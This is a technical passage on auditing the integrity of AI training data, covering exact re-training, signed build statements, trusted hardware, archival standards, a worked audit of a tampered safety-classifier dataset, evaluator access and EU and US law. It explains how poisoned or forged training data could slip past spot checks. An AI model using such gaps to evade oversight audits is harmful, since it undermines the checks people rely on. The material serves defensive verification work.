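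In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced training results exactly across three types of GPU. The trainer calculates with extra digits and records which way it rounds whenever another GPU might round differently, and the auditor then rounds the same way. This worked for an image model and for GPT-2, including fine-tuning.

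In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the order of every calculation in training a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay a single training step on a different kind of GPU, or on an ordinary processor, and compare the results bit for bit. The exact arithmetic made training about five times slower than usual.

Other recent work suggests that exact repetition is becoming practical:

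- The training software of DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).
- *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes fully reproducible reinforcement learning.
- *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a way to reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, without changes to the developer's software. Training also includes other operations, which an auditor would have to match too.

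### The cost of re-running

Choi and colleagues consider full repetition too expensive as a routine check on large models, because a government auditor would need as much computing as all the developers combined. Re-running a random sample is cheaper, but the sampling problem from the spot checks returns. If a share s of the segments is false and the auditor re-runs k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

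1 − (1 − s)^k

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, derived this formula for fabricated segments, and it roughly matched their tests on very small networks. The formula holds only if the developer cannot predict which segments the auditor will choose. In their design, the developer first publishes a hash of its checkpoints, and a random value generated after publication determines which segments are checked.

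For the example dataset, suppose each training step uses 33 records, so one pass takes 1,000 steps, and the developer makes three passes. If the 32 altered labels are all in different steps, they affect 96 of the 3,000 steps. Re-running 30 random steps exactly would give the auditor about a 62% chance of catching at least one affected step, and re-running 93 would give a 95% chance. If only one step were false, re-running 30 would give a 1% chance of catching it.

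*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that requires more work from the developer. Software on the developer's machines signs a short fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every training step, and replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. This slowed a two-GPU run of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. It caught undeclared additions to the data that Choi and colleagues' test missed, and was nearly certain to catch them in amounts known to poison a model. But the additions were spread evenly over the run, and a short fine-tuning run has fewer affected steps to catch.

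A cryptographic proof would let the developer show that it had computed every update correctly from the committed data, without revealing the data or requiring the auditor to re-run anything. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of the model as the natural starting point. According to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still require a lot of computation and are hard to use for routine training of large models. Liu and Sharma cite one system that needs less than a second per update for 10 million parameters. At that speed, 3,000 updates would take under 50 minutes, but many safety classifiers have far more parameters.

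### Forged data

A dishonest developer might present the true checkpoints but claim they came from training on different records that change the weights in almost the same way. Researchers call this data forging. If it worked, the developer could present the archived dataset as the source of a model it had trained on other data.

Suliman and colleagues tested known forging methods on small models, including one that classified film reviews. When the forger replaced every record in a training step, the errors were at least 100 times larger than the differences between honest runs, and at least 10,000 times larger with more precise number formats. An auditor who had measured the differences between honest runs would notice the forgery. But when the forger replaced only one record in 100 and the model used a low-precision format, some errors were no larger than those differences. This is a concern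 for the example dataset, where an altered record would usually be the only one in its step.

Exact arithmetic removes most of this risk, because the auditor no longer has to accept small errors. The forger would need different records that produce exactly the same update. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid records that do this may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. For developers who use cryptographic proofs, *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known forging methods.

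### Signed build statements

If the auditor trusts the developer's training system, there is a much cheaper method. Software companies already use signed statements to show which source code a program came from. A common format for them is in-toto. SLSA, a set of industry guidelines pronounced "salsa", defines levels of security for the systems that produce the statements. For the training run on 2 July, a statement could contain:

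| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Hash of the finished classifier |
| Inputs | Hashes of the training records, the base model and the training code |
| Parameters | Three passes, 33 records per step, random seed, column names |
| Builder | The developer's training cluster |
| Time | 2 July 2026, 09:00 to 09:20 UTC |

The auditor compares the output hash with the hash of the classifier in use, and the input hash with the hash of the archived data, which takes seconds. The insider's swap would be obvious, because the training system would have recorded the hash of the altered file, which would not match the archive's.

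*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) gives a longer list of training facts to record, including the type of chip and a checksum of the training log. It proposes that a company quarantine any model that arrives without sufficient evidence. It presents a design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet. The system in *Atlas* (2025) links the statements by including in each new statement the hashes of earlier ones. An auditor could then trace the classifier back through mixing and cleaning to the labelling firm's export.

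The list of inputs may be incomplete. According to *package v1*, the documentation of a code library for these statements, completeness is only "best effort" up to SLSA's third level, currently the highest for builds. A statement could therefore list the archived file correctly but omit another file that the training script downloaded during the run. The developer can prevent this by disconnecting the job from the network and letting it read only the files named in the job's order.

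In SLSA's draft of the format, the "builder" entry stands for everything that must be trusted to run the job and record it faithfully, including the hardware and the people who operate it. SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation the auditor trusts, but it does not address the risk from a malicious organisation.

### Trusted hardware

To rely less on its own staff, the developer can train the model in a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep even the machine's administrators from reading or altering what runs inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at startup, and that the auditor can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer. Newer GPUs can be part of the protected environment, but where only the main processor is protected, full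 training inside it is often impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which an unprotected GPU does the heavy calculation and a protected program recalculates random parts of it.

*Laminator* (2024) shows how such hardware could sign a statement about training that contains the hashes of the finished model, its architecture and its training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, for a similar system, that the auditor also needs detailed logs of the software and data, since a signed hash is of little use if the auditor cannot tell which file it belongs to.

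*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that cloud operators have to protect the hardware from physical attacks. Srivastava and colleagues warn that users lose all the guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

| Evidence | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|
| Re-run of random steps | That the developer committed to its checkpoints before the draw, and that the sample did not miss a false step |
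| Fingerprints signed during training | The same, and that the developer cannot forge the signing software |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Signed build statement | The training system, its administrators and the signing key |
| Signature from trusted hardware | The manufacturer, whoever guards the machine, and the program that ran |
| Full repeat | The auditor's own computers, and the base model and code from the developer |

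### Repeating the whole run

For a small classifier, the auditor can repeat the whole training run. At 40 tokens per prompt, three passes over the example dataset total about 4 million tokens. Donaghy and colleagues' exact method processed about 42,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight GPUs, so repeating the run would take about a minute and a half for a model of that size. Training with only 33 short prompts per step uses the hardware less efficiently, so 20 minutes may be more realistic. Even then, a fivefold slowdown hardly matters, and the repeat takes far less time than a thorough spot check.

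Along with the records, the developer has to archive the base model, the code, the settings, the random seed, and a note of which GPU and software versions it used, because the auditor needs them all for this check.

If the auditor's model matches the deployed classifier bit for bit, the developer's account is almost certainly true, because even one extra or altered record would nearly always have changed the weights. This is an inference from how exact training works. Srivastava and colleagues matched fine-tuning runs exactly but did not audit a safety classifier.

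If the models differ, the auditor can look for the step where they diverged. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, both sides build a hash tree from their checkpoints. With a checkpoint after each of the 3,000 steps, about 12 comparisons are enough to find the first step with different results. Suppose it is step 552, which uses record 18,204 and 32 others. The auditor could repeat that step 33 times, reversing a different label each time. If reversing record 18,204's label produces the developer's hash, the auditor has found the altered label, even if the insider has deleted the altered file. This is also an inference, and it would work only if just one label in that step had been changed.

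Without exact arithmetic, two training runs on the same archived data end with different weights, so the auditor can only compare how the models behave. Bowers and colleagues found that a poisoned classifier can pass fixed tests, so this comparison is weak evidence about a few dozen records.

Even an exact match cannot show that the data was sound. If somebody changed the 32 labels before the developer archived the dataset, the auditor's model will learn from the same false labels and match the developer's exactly, including any backdoor. The same happens if the base model was already poisoned, or if a setting for a reward model swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" columns. None of the experiments above tests this directly, but it follows because an exact repeat always produces the same output from the same inputs.

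The auditor can learn more by training on the earliest available copy. For the example dataset, the auditor would rebuild the data from the firm's batches and the correction log, as in the replay test, and load it with independently written code. A mismatch could then reveal labels that somebody changed after delivery, or an error in the developer's loading code. Labels that L-17 deliberately falsified would be in both copies, so the two models would still match.

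## Who keeps the archive and who may audit it

Training a second model on the earliest copy of the data works only if someone has kept that copy and lets the auditor use it. Archivists have standards for long-term record keeping. There is much less agreement on who may inspect an AI developer's data, though a few outside evaluators have had contracts on this since October 2026.

### What makes a repository trustworthy

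The standard description of a digital archive is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a model that space agencies developed for their own data and that ISO publishes as standard 14721. It prescribes no software. It sets out what an archive takes in, stores and gives out, as three kinds of package:

| Package | In the example dataset |
|---|---|
| Submission (intake) | Batch 37 as the labelling firm delivered it, with its row count, hash and signature |
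| Archival (storage) | All 66 batches, every version of the guideline, the receipts, the correction log, the hash tree, and notes on how to read the files |
| Dissemination (access) | Whatever a particular user receives, such as the training file, or record 18,204 with the 16 hashes that link it to the root |

In these terms, the training file is only an access package. A developer who keeps only this file has the prompts and labels but no longer has the evidence about them.

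The notes on how to read the files are easy to forget. If the label column contains only 0 and 1 and nobody wrote down which means "harmful", the file can pass every hash check and still be useless. If M-01, the model that labels some of the records, runs on another company's servers, the developer can archive its instructions but not the model. *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* (Tonkin and Tourte, 2024) lists such hosted models among the obstacles to reproducing research, because their behaviour can change after an update.

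ISO 16363 turns the OAIS model into over 100 criteria against which an outside body can audit an archive. They cover the organisation (staff, money, contracts), the handling of the data, and technical security. For example, an archive must have a plan for who takes over its holdings if it closes. Few AI companies are likely to have such a plan for their training data. Certification is demanding, and few archives have it. The US Government Publishing Office obtained it in 2018 for its online collection of federal documents. Many research repositories choose CoreTrustSeal instead, a lighter certificate based on a self-assessment that outside reviewers check.

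A developer could probably meet most of these criteria with its own archive. An auditor could then treat the certificate as evidence that the developer is unlikely to lose the data by accident. It would be weaker evidence against tampering, because the archive's administrators would still work for the company whose model is being examined.

### Three ways to keep the data

| | Developer keeps everything | Sealed deposit with an outside body | Developer keeps the data, outside body keeps the hashes |
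|---|---|---|---|
| Could an insider rewrite the history? | Yes, with access to both data and logs | Not for anything already deposited | Not without a mismatch |
| If the developer loses or deletes the data | Nobody can check or restore it | The outside copy remains | The hashes remain, but nobody can restore the labels |
| Who else holds harmful prompts? | Nobody | The outside body, in encrypted form | Nobody |
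| Main weakness | The auditor has to trust the party under audit | Someone has to keep the key safe | Deletion destroys the evidence |

The key to the deposit is usually split so that, for example, any two of three parties can open the deposit together. If only the developer held it, an insider could make the outside copy unreadable by losing the key. One break-in at the outside body could expose the whole dataset if that body held the key alone.

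The contract should also specify what the outside body may do with its copy. *Memory Without Origin* (Lo, 2026) warns libraries that a digitisation agreement may let the vendor keep copies with no limits on later use, in which case the library has allowed AI training without realising it. A labelling firm that keeps copies of its batches is in a similar position, and if the developer sets no limits on their use, its prompts may later be used to train a competitor's classifier.

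For most training data, depositing hashes is the sensible choice because it costs almost nothing and reveals no prompts. Safety data is small and important enough to justify also depositing a sealed full copy, which the outside body can use to renew an ageing hash tree.

### An audit of the example dataset

Suppose the developer keeps the data itself and sends its hashes and log entries to an outside archive every day. It froze the dataset on 30 June 2026 and trained the classifier on 2 July. An auditor arrives on 12 October and works through the seven questions drawn from the InterPARES requirements, giving each one of four grades:

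- *Shown*: the auditor has tested the point directly, or records held by two independent parties agree on it.
- *Presumed*: the normal procedure makes it likely, and nothing speaks against it.
- *Not shown*: the evidence is missing.
- *Contradicted*: the evidence points the other way.

| Question | Evidence requested | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who made each record, when, and under which guideline and batch? | The hourly register of labels, the firm's login records, all guideline versions, M-01's instructions | Shown for 54 batches, presumed for 12 |
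| 2. Who could change records, and is there a log? | List of accounts with write access, storage log | Not shown |
| 3. Would anyone notice a loss, and could they undo it? | Reports of monthly hash checks, a trial restoration of one batch | Shown |
| 4. Does each record have the prescribed form? | The frozen file, the approval dates of the guideline | Shown |
| 5. Which copy counts, and who vouches for it? | The frozen file, its hash at the outside archive, the signed statement from the training system | Contradicted |
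| 6. Is every handover documented? | The firm's export entries, the developer's receipts | Shown for 65 batches, presumed for one |
| 7. What did each step change, and where is that written down? | The firm's signed batches, the correction log, the list of removed duplicates | Shown for 371 changes, not shown for 7 |

Question 1 has a split grade because the firm routinely deletes login records after six months. The surviving records begin on 12 April, two weeks after labelling started. The register and the login records show the same people working at the same times for the later batches, but the auditor has only the register for the first 12.

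Question 4 produces a false alarm. A program finds 17 records that appear to cite guideline 3.2 up to two hours before it was approved. The labelling tool uses UTC, but the approval log uses Central European Summer Time, which is two hours ahead. After the auditor converts the times, all 17 records come after the approval.

The only receipt missing for question 6 is the one for batch 41. The firm logged the export, and the batch still matches the root the firm signed, so its contents arrived unchanged. Nobody can say who handled the file in transit, but that hardly matters for this batch.

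The serious problem appears under question 5. The frozen file matches the hash that the outside archive received on 30 June, but the training system's statement lists a different input file. The auditor asks for that file and compares the two. They differ in 32 rows, all changed from "harmful" to "harmless".

For question 7, the auditor replays the correction log on the firm's batches, compares the result with the frozen file, and finds that seven labels differ. An engineer remembers fixing a few obvious mistakes before the log began, which is plausible, but there is no written record of the changes. The developer can restore those seven labels and send them back to review.

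The auditor shouldn't average these grades. The contradicted finding means that the classifier in use was not trained on the dataset the developer archived, and five good findings don't offset that. The auditor can identify the 32 changed rows but not who changed them, because four engineers and an AI agent share the account that wrote the training file. The change may have been innocent. For example, an engineer may have relabelled some prompts for an experiment and left the file in the wrong folder. Either way, the developer should retrain from the frozen file, which takes about 20 minutes, and give every user and agent a separate account.

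If the developer had kept everything itself, an insider with write access to the archive could have made the same 32 changes in the frozen file and replaced its hash. The two files would then have matched, and the auditor would have graded question 5 "presumed". The auditor would have found the changes only under question 7, and only because the labelling firm had its own signed copy.

### Four obstacles

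Developers have good reasons to keep outsiders from reading this data. A safety classifier's training set may include prompts about weapons or poisons, and its guideline shows exactly which prompts the classifier allows. But most of the audit above requires hashes, labels and times rather than prompts. The auditor had to read only the 39 rows that no log explained.

Other checks do need the text. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from the AI evaluator Apollo Research, proposes outside "data inspections" of fine-tuning datasets and reward models. It distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences. A developer can protect bulk data by having the evaluator work on the developer's machines and limiting how much can leave them, but for short secrets it can rely only on a confidentiality agreement. By this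 reasoning, the 33,000 prompts are easier to protect than the guideline.

The post also describes a version in which the evaluator never sees the data. The evaluator sends instructions for a grading model, and the developer runs it and returns the scores, perhaps with the highest-scoring examples. This would suit a search for labels that contradict their written reasons. It is weaker for a tampering audit because the developer could run the grader on a clean copy. The developer would first have to show that the graded file has the same hash as the training file.

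Evaluators need some secrecy too, because a developer who knew in advance which rows an auditor would spot-check could correct just those. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect both sides' privacy, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to do so.

Privacy law is a harder obstacle, because a permanent log conflicts with people's right to have their data erased. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for their personal data to be corrected or erased, and lets them withdraw their consent. Tonkin and Tourte say preservation should make it easier both to re-create models from source data and to remove data on request. These aims can conflict, because nobody can repeat the training exactly once the developer deletes a record.

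The developer can reduce the conflict in several ways:

- The labelling firm alone keeps the list that links L-17 to a name. If L-17 asks for erasure, the firm deletes that entry, and the auditor can still group L-17's records by ID.
- The outside log holds only hashes, each computed with a long random number. If the developer deletes a record and its random number, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing.
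- When someone's data has to go, the log notes the record number, the date and the legal reason. The auditor can then tell a lawful deletion from a secret one.
- The firm checks each batch against its login records at delivery, signs the result and deletes the login records on schedule. In the audit above, this would have covered the first 12 batches.

L-17's records remain personal data under the GDPR as long as the firm keeps its list, and a detailed work schedule might identify the person even after the firm deletes the list. Once the list is deleted, an auditor can no longer interview L-17, though the answers would have been weak evidence anyway.

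Lawyers may object to keeping good records because they can help the other side in a copyright suit. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and a precise list of sources is valuable evidence in such cases. This is a real risk for developers who used text without permission, but a weaker reason to keep no records of safety data, much of which developers generate or commission. Integrity audits also mostly need different records. A log showing that L-17 labelled record 18,204 on 14 May doesn't show where any book came from. US courts can also punish a company for deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, so a developer is safer following a fixed retention schedule than deciding under pressure what to keep.

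The last obstacle is the cost of staff. Storing a dataset of this size costs very little, but people must be paid to answer the auditor's requests, and archivists have long objected that no form can replace trained staff. Tonkin and Tourte report little established good practice for preserving machine-learning data. They list lack of time, funding and incentives among the reasons for poor documentation, and note that secure platforms for work on sensitive data tend to be difficult and expensive.

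A recent biosecurity review gives an idea of the effort an audit can take. SecureBio examined the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report. It received 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered over 70 further questions in two months, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026). An integrity audit should be quicker because programs do most of the comparing, but people still have to investigate questions such as who used a shared account at a particular time.

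Who should pay the auditors is also unsettled. Akinai reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support for such evaluators by 15 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

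### What outside evaluators can see now

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the widest access so far. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company equipment, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information, including training information, is too sensitive to publish, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Akinai lists customer data, legally privileged material, and model architecture as examples of what METR does not get. Training datasets are not among those examples, so METR could presumably ask for them.

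OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors". *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the last two of which study model behaviour and model internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which assessors may receive "training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs.

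| Arrangement | Training data in scope | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not on the list of exclusions | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes, "relevant training data" and records of interventions in training | Whether models could covertly work against their developer |
| METR at OpenAI | Text the model produced during its largest reinforcement learning run | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed |
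| Transluce at OpenAI | Transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mainly the model's internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

Of the five arrangements, Apollo's assessment comes closest to an integrity audit. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of its four topics is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control. That question concerns what models learn from the data. None of the five arrangements has the stated purpose of checking who last changed a label. But the intervention records Apollo will receive resemble a correction log, and an evaluator who already has those records and the data could add a replay test with little extra work.

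The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the example audit, this rule would cover the engineer's memory of seven early corrections. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar safeguard for access. During the six-week pilot, Transluce can request further material, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined to provide, so the public would learn of a request for a dataset's custody log even if OpenAI refused it.

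Many safety researchers find the OpenAI programme too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts it with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

An auditor with broad access may still be unable to publish everything it finds. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions on risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which METR was allowed to disclose. An integrity audit may need fewer redactions, because competitors can't learn how to train a model from a result such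 as "65 of 66 receipts found".

None of these arrangements covers evidence held by other companies. The labelling firm owns the login records used to confirm who labelled 54 batches, and it has not signed the developer's agreement with the evaluator. The developer would need a clause in its contract with the firm allowing auditors to inspect those records.

The number of auditors may grow. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that Washington is considering giving it legal force. According to Anthropic, one of the six, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Any audit standards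 that follow would be the natural place to require custody logs for safety data. If the standards don't mention training data, each auditor will have to negotiate access to it.

### What the law requires

Laws on training data mostly require developers to disclose where the data came from, not to prove that nobody has changed it since. Only one of the four main provisions deals with tampering directly.

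| Provision | Applies from | On sources | On integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (high-risk systems) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Origin of the data, labelling, cleaning | Data should be as free of errors as possible |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk systems) | The same dates | Nothing | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Public summary of training content | Nothing |
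| California AB 2013 (generative AI) | 1 January 2026 | Public summary of datasets, with sources or owners | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data |

Articles 10 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they apply from December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

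Article 15 is the exception, because it calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set". It does not specify the measures, so a developer could use hashes and access controls or argue that something else is enough. It also covers only high-risk systems. A safety classifier for a general chatbot would usually not be a high-risk system, though it could be part of one.

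The public summary under Article 53 is meant to help copyright holders and others see what went into a general-purpose model. The European Commission's template for it covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, so safety data should appear there in some form. But like a datasheet, the summary would stay the same if somebody changed 32 labels, and so would the one that AB 2013 requires. Under AB 2013, a developer has to state whether it cleaned or modified a dataset and why, but an answer about the whole dataset does not help an auditor find an unauthorised change. The law concerns systems that generate content, so it may not cover a classifier that only produces a score. It probably does cover preference data used to fine-tune a chatbot.

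Voluntary disclosure also focuses on where the data came from. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers, gives OpenAI 0 for not naming its largest public data sources and 1 for naming its web crawler. A developer could get full marks on both without showing whether the data had changed since the crawler collected it.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act lets national market surveillance authorities demand full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where their task requires it. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but this duty does not mention the datasets. An authority that requests the data in the eighth year may therefore find that only the documentation still exists.
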